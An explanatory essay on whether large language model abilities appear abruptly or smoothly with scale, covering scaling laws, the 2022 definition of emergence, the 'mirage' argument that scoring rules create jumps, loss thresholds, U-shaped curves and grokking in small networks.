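# Will AI abilities arrive in jumps or grow smoothly, and is "how smart will AI become" the right question?

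## Scale, loss and what is meant by an emergent ability

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. As developers have built larger models, the average error of those predictions has fallen along a smooth curve, and engineers can forecast much of it before they train a model. But scores on some tasks stay near the level of random guessing through several increases in size and then climb. Any account of whether AI abilities will arrive in jumps has to explain both patterns. The usual word for the second pattern, "emergent", has made this harder because people use it for at least four separate claims. Whether a curve is smooth or abrupt also depends on what someone has chosen to plot, so the question is tied to a further dispute over whether there is a single quantity called intelligence to forecast at all.

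### Training and the scaling laws

A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The smallest version of GPT-3, the model family that OpenAI described in 2020, has 125 million of them and the largest has 175 billion. Training sets their values. The program takes a passage from a large collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Researchers measure the computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are individual additions and multiplications. "Scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of computation and the amount of text.

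The error, or loss, for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, and zero if the model was certain of the right token. Averaging the loss over text held back from training gives one number per model, and lower is better.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on collections from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and plotted the loss. It fell as a power law in parameters, in data and in computation, so long as neither of the other two ran short. For parameters, written N, the fitted law is

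$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or 0.95, whatever the starting size. By this formula, a model with 13 billion parameters has a loss of about 1.96, and one with 175 billion, thirteen times as many, has a loss of about 1.60. The probability that the model typically assigns to the right token therefore rises from about 14% to about 20%. Doubling the computation lowers the loss even less. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent for computation at 0.050, so ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys later measurements, reports that nearly all pure power-law fits give an exponent close to that value.

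A pure power law would eventually take the loss to zero, which is impossible because no one can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a floor: $L(C) = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the scale and $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in scale removes. It treats the law as a local empirical model, since the slope differs between experimental regimes. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that these fits normally hold the architecture and training data constant, and that the coefficients may change when those do. Within such limits, the laws have predicted well. Before OpenAI finished GPT-4, it fitted a curve with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation, and correctly forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code.

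Researchers do not yet agree on why the loss follows a power law. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent that relates loss to the amount of training data from two measurable properties of text: how fast uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context grows, and how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The prediction has no free parameters, and it matched the results of small models trained on Wikipedia articles. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law loss curves for small networks trained on random walks over a random graph, data that contain no power laws. The loss therefore does not seem to need the special statistics of human language to follow a power law, though those statistics may set the exponent.

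### Flat, then steep

People care more about what a model can do than about its average error. To measure what it can do, researchers give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and score its answers using a rule called a metric. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested eight sizes of the model this way. Each prompt contained some solved examples and a new problem, and only exactly correct answers counted. One unusual task gave the model a word with its letters cycled round, such as "lyinevitab", and asked it to restore the original, "inevitably".

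| Parameters | Loss by the formula | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | Cycled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.78 | 2.0% | 0.15% | 4.6% |
| 2.7 billion | 2.20 | 8.9% | 0.75% | 16.7% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.06 | 11.9% | 0.90% | 21.9% |
| 13 billion | 1.96 | 55.5% | 8.4% | 27.7% |
| 175 billion | 1.60 | 100% | 80.4% | 37.9% |

The values in the loss column are calculated from the formula above, which Kaplan and colleagues fitted to smaller models and a different collection of text, so they show the expected trend rather than measured values. Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the expected loss falls by 5%, while the score on two-digit sums rises from 12% to 56%. The score on three-digit sums stays below 1% across a fiftyfold increase in size and ends at 80%. Over the same range, the cycled-letters score rises only a few points at a time.

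*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) shows how models can improve while their score stays flat. GPT-3 models of increasing size were asked who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The tiny models put no significant probability on the right names. Larger ones recognised that the question was about a president, but favoured George Washington both times. Only the largest answered both questions correctly. The loss on the correct answer, however, improved smoothly with size. Some of the abruptness may therefore come from the scoring rule, though this is disputed.

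### The definition of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the flat-then-steep pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which collects dozens of cases from earlier work. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". One example is an arithmetic test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero on it until training reaches about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Scores for LaMDA, a Google model family, rise at 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). Another example is MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on it, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

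Where a threshold lies is partly a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues place the threshold for three-digit addition at the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which got 8% right. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), a summary for general readers, describes performance on multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters that could settle the question.

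Taken literally, the definition also covers almost every ability, because a model with one or two parameters can do nothing. Wei, the paper's first author, accepts this point in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* and credits the linguist Tal Linzen with suggesting that a definition should name a minimum size. The 2022 paper narrows the term by adding two conditions. Performance must stay near random up to some scale and then rise well above random, and the rise must not be predictable by extrapolating from smaller models.

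Wei and colleagues trace the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. They draw on a later formulation to condense it into the principle that quantitative changes in a system bring qualitative changes in its behaviour. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, read Anderson as making a more specific point. The laws that govern particles have symmetries, large collections of particles often break those symmetries, and physicists then need new variables and new rules to describe the collection. On this reading, "different" refers to the description and implies nothing about how quickly the change happens. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a survey that runs from physics to sociology, also defines emergence by novelty. Water, for example, is wet, although no single water molecule is. He lists discontinuity and unpredictability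 among the features that people associate with emergence but that no one has shown to be necessary or sufficient for it.

### Four claims in one word

"Emergent" can mean that a score rises sharply, from near chance to high over a narrow range of scale. Researchers need models at closely spaced sizes to establish this, and they rarely have them. Google's PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Critics point out that if a model with 1,000,000 parameters scores 50%, one with 1,000,001 would hardly score 90%, so enough intermediate models would turn any jump into a slope. Wei grants that this may be true and replies that the flat stretch would remain, and that nobody could extrapolate the later rise from it. This is a good reply, but it supports a different claim, that the rise was not predicted.

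Whether a change can be predicted depends on the forecaster's method as well as the shape of the curve. An abrupt change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature, and a gradual one can surprise people who never measured it. Wei notes that small models with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's computation were enough to predict its loss on some evaluations, while other behaviours cannot be predicted even from models with half the computation. A flat curve can also mislead experts. On the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its full size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the conventional design and rose above chance at 540 billion parameters. For anyone planning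 ahead, the claim about predictability matters most, because people have time to prepare for a steep rise if they know when it will come.

A third use of the word covers abilities that the developers did not aim for when they trained the model to predict the next token. These abilities need not appear suddenly. GPT-3's developers thought that words with cycled letters were unlikely to occur in the training text, though they could not confirm it, and the model's score at restoring such words rose smoothly. It is also hard to verify that an ability is emergent in this sense, since that depends on what a vast body of text contains. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that training on language may implicitly program a model with functions such as arithmetic. If so, the ability is unplanned but not very surprising.

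The strictest sense of emergence comes from complexity science and requires a new internal organisation. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word for cases in which a system has reorganised so that a shorter description, using a few higher-level variables, predicts its behaviour without reference to the microscopic detail. Engineers, for example, can treat water as a continuous fluid with pressure and mass and ignore the positions of individual molecules. For a language model, someone would have to find such variables among its parameters and activations and show that they predict what the model does. A steep benchmark curve cannot show this, because performance can jump without emergence, as when a program that fails completely works once a programmer adds its last control loop. A system can also reorganise without any jump in its scores.

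OthelloGPT, the nearest candidate for emergence that Krakauer and colleagues discuss, involves no scaling. Researchers trained this network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. Later work described that representation as a large bag of heuristics, and the evidence that the network uses it to choose moves is weak. Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence for emergence in language models provocative and incomplete. They also warn against comparing it to freezing or magnetism, where structure appears without anyone putting it there, because training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually to fit a rich body of human text.

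Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, disagrees. He holds that the abilities are emergent in the full sense because they arise from the cooperation of simple units and no one can derive them from the behaviour of any single unit. He thinks arguments about metrics miss this point. Part of his case is that neural networks are extremely sensitive to their starting values. Changing one parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ at the start of training can alter the outcome as much as choosing new starting values for every parameter. But this sensitivity exists before the network has learned anything, so it can hardly show which abilities, if any, come with a new organisation. Passing the test that Krakauer and colleagues propose would be harder and more informative.

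### Three horizontal axes

The examples so far compare finished models of different sizes. Charts of AI progress also often show the number of steps within one training run, or the date, on the horizontal axis. A finding on one of these three axes does not carry over to the others.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss also follows a regular pattern within a training run. After a short initial period, it fits the formula for model size plus a second term that shrinks with more training steps, so researchers can roughly predict the later part of a run from the early part. Particular abilities can still appear suddenly during training because of how networks learn.

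The relevant measure of progress over time is the frontier, the best score that any model has reached by a given date, which depends on which models developers choose to build and when they publish. All the GPT-3 models in the table appeared in one paper in May 2020, so the rise from 0.15% to 80% on three-digit sums is a vertical line when plotted by date. It would still be vertical if the paper had included a hundred intermediate sizes. A rise that is steep with scale can also be gradual over time. Suppose a score goes from chance to near-perfect over a tenfold range of computation, which looks steep on a chart that spans many powers of ten. If the computation used in the largest training run doubles each year, the rise takes more than three years, and anyone who follows the field sees it happen in stages.

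The scale at which an ability appears can also fall as methods improve, so "emerges at 13 billion parameters" describes one family of models, trained in one way, at one time. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance, while PaLM did better than chance with only 62 billion. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. The threshold for arithmetic has fallen much further. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whereas the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 12% on two-digit sums. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different tests.

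People are also most likely to confuse fast progress with discontinuous progress when they measure it against calendar time. A discontinuity is an advance well ahead of the earlier trend, and its size is the number of months or years the earlier trend would have taken to get as far. A hypothetical quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and about four-thousandfold in four years, yet every point is where the previous points would predict. A second hypothetical quantity, which grows 2% a year for decades and then 20% in a single year, makes about nine years of ordinary progress in that year but is still growing far more slowly than the first. A trend can also speed up without a discontinuity, if the doubling time shortens from a year to four months. A forecaster who kept extrapolating the old rate would then fall further behind every month, even though no single release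 was far ahead of the one before it.

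## Whether sudden jumps come from the model or from the scoring rule

### The tasks that seemed to jump

The evidence that abilities appear abruptly comes largely from results that Wei and colleagues gathered from five model families: GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. The smallest of these models took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to train and the largest took 2.5 × 10²⁴, nearly a million times as many. The reported thresholds for sudden improvement are spread across that range.

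| Ability | Model family | Parameters at threshold | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
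| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Gopher came in sizes of 0.4, 1.4, 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so, like GPT-3 and PaLM, it has a wide gap before its largest model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, the three smaller models did no better than guessing, while the largest scored more than 20% above chance.

The largest body of evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. Two of the 2022 paper's authors sorted 210 of them by hand and classed 67 as emergent. Performance jumped on 25 of these with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and on the other 42 only with PaLM. Of the remaining tasks, 58 improved smoothly, 45 were too hard for every model, and 40 fitted none of these categories, often because the results were noisy or unrelated to size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025),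 a survey of the dispute, counts 137 claimed cases of emergence from BIG-Bench and elsewhere.

Whether a task is on the smooth list or the emergent list depends a good deal on its setup. Several versions of "simple arithmetic" are on the smooth list, while "modified arithmetic" is on the emergent list. A task called just "arithmetic" is on neither, because its scores jump at one billion parameters and Wei and colleagues had no category for that. They also found no clear trend by subject matter. They expected reasoning and mathematics to dominate the emergent list, but arithmetic had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, while analogies, word senses, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest.

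### The argument that the metric makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, propose that what the emergent tasks share is the way researchers score them. BIG-Bench's creators had already noticed that accuracy could look abrupt on a task while the loss did not. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this observation into an argument that others could test:

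1. Within a family of models, the loss per token falls smoothly with size, so the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly.
2. Nearly all claimed emergent abilities come from metrics that distort this probability. Exact match gives a point only if every token is right, and multiple-choice grading gives one only if the correct option has the highest probability.
3. Researchers test few model sizes on a limited number of questions, so they record a small model's low score as zero and miss the intermediate stages of the rise.
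4. Smooth improvement, distorted and sampled in this way, looks like a flat line followed by a steep climb.

They conclude that a flat-then-steep score is no evidence of an abrupt change in the model.

If the loss per token is $L$, the probability of a correct token is $p = e^{-L}$. If an answer has $n$ tokens and errors are independent, the whole answer is correct with probability $p^n$. Suppose four models of increasing size each have to produce a 30-token answer.

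| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Exact match, all 30 right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.1% | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 4% | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 74% | 0.3 |

The last column is a partial-credit metric that approximates token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Going from the smallest model to the next removes three errors, the biggest gain in the table, but raises exact match by only four points. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 per-token accuracy removes only 1.2 errors but raises exact match by more than fifty points. Ordinary tests exaggerate the contrast because they are too coarse to measure very low exact-match rates. On a test of 100 such questions, the smallest model would score zero about 88% of the time.

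The climb also comes at a higher per-token accuracy when the answer is longer. If the answer is 300 tokens instead of 30, a model that gets 99% of tokens right produces a perfect answer only 5% of the time. It must get 99.9% of tokens right to produce a perfect answer 74% of the time.

This calculation makes two important simplifications. It treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge they are not. If a model's mistakes cluster in some answers and leave others entirely correct, exact match is higher than $p^n$ and the distortion is weaker. The table also leaves out how much larger each model is than the one above it. Under the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to general text, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. So if models go from the top row to the bottom on some task within a tenfold increase in size, their loss on that task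 must fall far faster than the average loss on text. The metric can make a fairly quick improvement look like a jump, but it doesn't explain why the improvement was quick.

### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on arithmetic. They asked the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, to multiply two 2-digit numbers and add two 4-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores followed the familiar pattern, staying flat and then rising steeply as models got larger. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the improvement was steady. They also generated many more test problems and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. Exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^n$ predicts.

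This is good evidence about arithmetic, the task the calculation fits best. It is weaker evidence of smoothness in general, because four models, the largest of them 26 times the size of the next, cannot show much about the shape of a curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues next searched all of BIG-Bench for candidate jumps, using a score that divides the total change in performance across a model family by the typical change from one size to the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any candidates. Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities involved only 4 of the 39, and more than 92% of the cases on it were scored by exact match or multiple-choice grading. That percentage would be weaker evidence that the scoring rule causes jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway.

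A fairer comparison keeps the task and the model fixed and changes only the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, whose outputs were available, on tasks where its performance had seemed to jump under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigns to the right option.

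"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some of the claimed jumps could be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million). Anyone who searches that many curves for a sudden rise will probably find a few.

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps deliberately. They chose image models because, to their knowledge, nobody had reported abrupt abilities there. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but showed a jump when a point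 required several correct classifications in a row. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump when the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that this happened in any particular language task.

### Wei's replies

Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under softer metrics, but he argues that the jumps still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not help the person who asked. Wei is right that the jumps matter to users. Someone who can use only a perfect 30-token answer gets almost nothing from a model that is right on 80% of tokens and a great deal from one that is right on 99%. But the threshold for usefulness depends on the person's needs, and the model may have improved steadily as it passed that threshold, so his argument does not show that the jump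 comes from the model.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on a task falls smoothly, but Wei also points to a case where it does not. On a BIG-Bench task that asks models to transliterate text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, LaMDA's loss has a large kink, so the model's improvement itself changes pace. The 2022 paper by Wei and his colleagues compared the loss with the usual scores on six emergent tasks. The loss improved on all six while the scores were still flat, which supports the mirage argument. But on the three tasks where the model writes out an answer, the loss curve also bent at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply.

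Wei also says that jumps survive on some tasks under metrics that give partial credit. Those metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which score a model's text by the words and word sequences it shares with a reference text. BLEU multiplies together the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence can score zero however many single words it gets right. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that BLEU and one version of ROUGE both fall sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. A jump under these metrics could therefore come from the scoring rule, as it can under exact match.

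Sudden jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to explain with the mirage argument, because the model answers with a single letter and errors can't compound across tokens. The grade on one question still flips from 0 to 1 when the right option overtakes the others. But a benchmark averages hundreds or thousands of questions, so if different questions flipped at different model sizes, the average would rise gradually. The average rises steeply only if many questions flip at about the same size, and all-or-nothing grading doesn't explain why they would.

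### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against the loss on the training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. At regular intervals during training, they tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on varying amounts of text. On each set of questions, the results for models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

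On eight of the twelve sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. Two of the four are sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. The other two are GSM8K, a set of maths word problems in English, and its Chinese translation. The agreement among the four is striking, but because they cover only two kinds of task in two languages, it is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

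Du and colleagues propose a new definition on this basis: an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If $\eta$ is the threshold in the loss, and the loss depends on size as $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$ for a fixed amount of training text, the ability appears once

$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

More training text lowers the loss at every model size, so a model needs fewer parameters to reach the loss at which an ability appears, even though that loss stays the same. This would explain why LLaMA-13B, a later Meta model trained on more and better-filtered text, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

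To test whether the metric caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as the mirage argument would predict, but they argue that this early improvement has nothing to do with answering questions. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors on all four options, so lower is better. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average if each letter is right equally often, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, and only a score below 0.75 is evidence that it can do better than guessing.

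Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA test. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on their four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The apparently smooth gain in ability would then be mostly small models learning to hedge. This reply depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the score. Du and colleagues make that guess because, without the division, the smallest model's score on one task would be implausibly good.

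Wei and colleagues had found something similar in 2022. On three multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's loss fell on both the right and the wrong options as the model grew, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at the model size where accuracy rose. So a model's loss on the right answer can fall while the model still can't tell it from a wrong one. This is a serious problem for the mirage argument on multiple-choice tasks, where softer metrics may be smooth because they measure something other than the ability in question.

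In Du and colleagues' results, performance past the threshold climbs gradually as the loss falls, so the curve bends there but does not jump. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, and they caution that losses from different training datasets are not directly comparable.

### Curves that fall before they rise

On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger, then rises again at still larger sizes. Wei considers these U-shaped curves clear cases of emergence and doubts that any change of metric would make them smooth or predictable.

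The usual explanation is that the real task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which collects tasks from a contest to find cases where bigger models do worse, illustrates this with negated questions. For example, a model must say what a beagle is *not*, and the distractor is the association between beagles and dogs. The smallest models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models have learned the association but miss the "not", so they confidently choose the wrong answer and score below chance. Large enough models can do both tasks.

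It is hard to tell in advance whether a falling curve will turn back up. The largest model in the contest had 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) ran the contest's eleven tasks on PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Six of the falling curves turned back up, four kept falling, and one task showed steady improvement. Adding a single solved example to the prompt made the four that kept falling U-shaped or flat. GPT-4 later reversed the decline on at least one task, Hindsight Neglect, according to *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023).

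The calculation with 30 tokens cannot produce a curve that falls and then rises. Raising a probability to the 30th power exaggerates differences between models but never changes their order, so if exact match falls as models grow, per-token accuracy on the task must have fallen somewhere too. These cases therefore show that performance on a particular task can get worse while the average loss keeps falling smoothly. They are better evidence that performance is hard to predict than that it changes suddenly, since a curve can fall and rise gradually.

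Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, suggest that distractors might also explain flat stretches. They tested 56 models on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks, using a continuous metric based on the probability of the right option. Under this metric, Persian question-answering improved smoothly, while MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. When they sorted each task's questions by difficulty, they found that larger models got worse and then better on hard questions, but better, then worse, then better again on easy ones. The two patterns roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until both were rising, then rose sharply.

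One of their hard questions asks where heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", a probability of 18%. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be a better answer if the question had no "doesn't".

However, part of the mirror image between easy and hard questions may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo call a question hard if models below the threshold did badly on it. Suppose the smallest models spread their probability evenly and medium-sized ones guess confidently without knowing the answer. Sorting by results would put the lucky guesses in the easy group and the unlucky ones in the hard group, so the two curves would move apart and come back together even without a distractor. One of their easiest questions asks roughly what share of Americans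 favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models leaned towards 90%, but they probably hadn't learned this as a fact. In either case, models can change a lot before their average score rises.

### Why writing out the steps helps only larger models

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write intermediate steps before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that this improved results only for models of about 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei offers this as another example of emergence that reflects a qualitative change in the model.

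But writing out the steps can go from harmful to helpful without an abrupt change in reasoning. On a hypothetical problem with five steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves the problem 8% of the time. If it would be right 10% of the time by answering directly, writing out the steps hurts it. A larger model with 90% accuracy per step solves the problem 59% of the time, so writing out the steps helps it a lot even if its direct answers have improved to 20%. Accuracy with and without the written steps could both rise smoothly with model size, and the point where the first overtakes the second would still look like the arrival of a new ability.

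The model size at which writing out steps starts to help also depends on training. When researchers trained LaMDA models to write out the steps of 8-digit addition, the steps helped models with as few as about 40 million parameters. The models that benefited from a prompt alone were more than a thousand times larger. It seems that small models couldn't reliably produce the steps without being trained to.

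Havlík cites a related explanation for abilities that researchers test by putting solved examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning, which is a model's capacity to pick up a task from the examples in its prompt. If they are right, many apparent jumps would reduce to one, but researchers would still have to find out how in-context learning grows with model size.

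### How much warning a smooth metric gives

Schaeffer drew a bolder conclusion in public than in the paper. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, tells readers not to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence and quotes him: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The paper does not support this. It states that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the published claims appear to be mirages. Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore answers from PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, which supplied many of the best examples, because those models were closed to outside researchers.

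Predicting an ability, rather than drawing a smooth curve afterwards, requires choosing the right softer metric beforehand, extrapolating it from small models, and knowing what value of it corresponds to success on the real task. In 2022, Wei and colleagues could see the loss on six emergent tasks improving while the scores were still flat, but this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Whether anyone has since made better predictions is a separate question from whether the metric caused the jump.

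The dispute was still open in 2026, when *Agentic Large Language Models* called the suddenness contested and repeated the claim that the underlying metrics follow a smooth, predictable power law. There is good evidence for roughly this pattern in exact-match scoring of long answers, so a steep curve on such a test is no longer convincing evidence that a model has changed abruptly. The claim is much less secure for multiple choice, because both Du and colleagues and Wu and Lo found thresholds under continuous metrics.

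A smooth average loss curve does not rule out sudden learning. The average covers every kind of text, and Du and colleagues note that a model may have mastered one pattern in its training text, such as addition, while it is still learning the rest. Suppose one token in ten thousand depends on a particular skill, and a model acquires that skill all at once, so its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1. The average loss would fall by 0.0004, which is too little to notice on the overall curve.

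## How learning itself can produce jumps

Training changes a network's parameters a little at a time, so it is not obvious how a skill could appear suddenly. Researchers have mostly studied these jumps in small networks, where they can work out what individual parts do and track them through training. In several cases they have found a long, gradual change inside the network that improves the score only at the end.

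### A task with no credit for being close

In a task called sparse parity, a network receives a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and must classify the number of 1s in certain positions as odd or even. It has to learn which positions count. If three out of 50 do, there are 19,600 possible sets. A network that has found two of the right positions still gets half its answers wrong, because the bit in the third position reverses the answer half the time.

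In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task, from single neurons to small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. With almost all of them, the error stayed about the same for a long time and then dropped rapidly. Training does not seem to be a blind search that eventually hits on the right set, because such a search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million runs did. The length of a run also depended mostly on the network's starting values, and much less on which examples it saw.

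Barak and colleagues show mathematically that, for some simple networks, training gradually strengthens the connections to the right positions. This continues throughout the plateau, though the loss and the error hardly change until the end. But two of their designs, wide networks with a different internal function, improved steadily from the start on the same task under the same scoring rule. So the jump depends on how a particular kind of network learns the task.

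### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples early and only much later starts getting new ones right, a delayed jump known as grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

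They then worked out how the trained network adds:

1. It places each of the two numbers at an angle on a circle, as on a clock face.
2. It combines the two angles into the angle of the sum, using standard trigonometric identities.
3. It gives each possible answer a score, which is highest when the answer's angle matches the angle of the sum.
4. It does this on five circles, around which the numbers run at different speeds, and adds up the scores.

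If the two numbers are $a$ and $b$, the score for a possible answer $c$ is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \quad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52$$

The network needs several circles because a single circle cannot clearly separate every wrong answer from the right one. On the circle with $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. On the circle with $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's performance fell to chance when they deleted the five frequencies and improved slightly when they deleted all the others.

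This let them follow the circuit, the set of parts that carries out the addition, while the network was still failing on new examples. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in, and again with only those five removed. Both measures improved continuously before the test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training examples, then built the circuit, and then lost the memorised answers through weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the parameters. Test accuracy jumped during this last phase, when the circuit was already in place. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, noise from the memorised answers had been drowning out the general method. Grokking did not happen without weight decay or a similar pressure.

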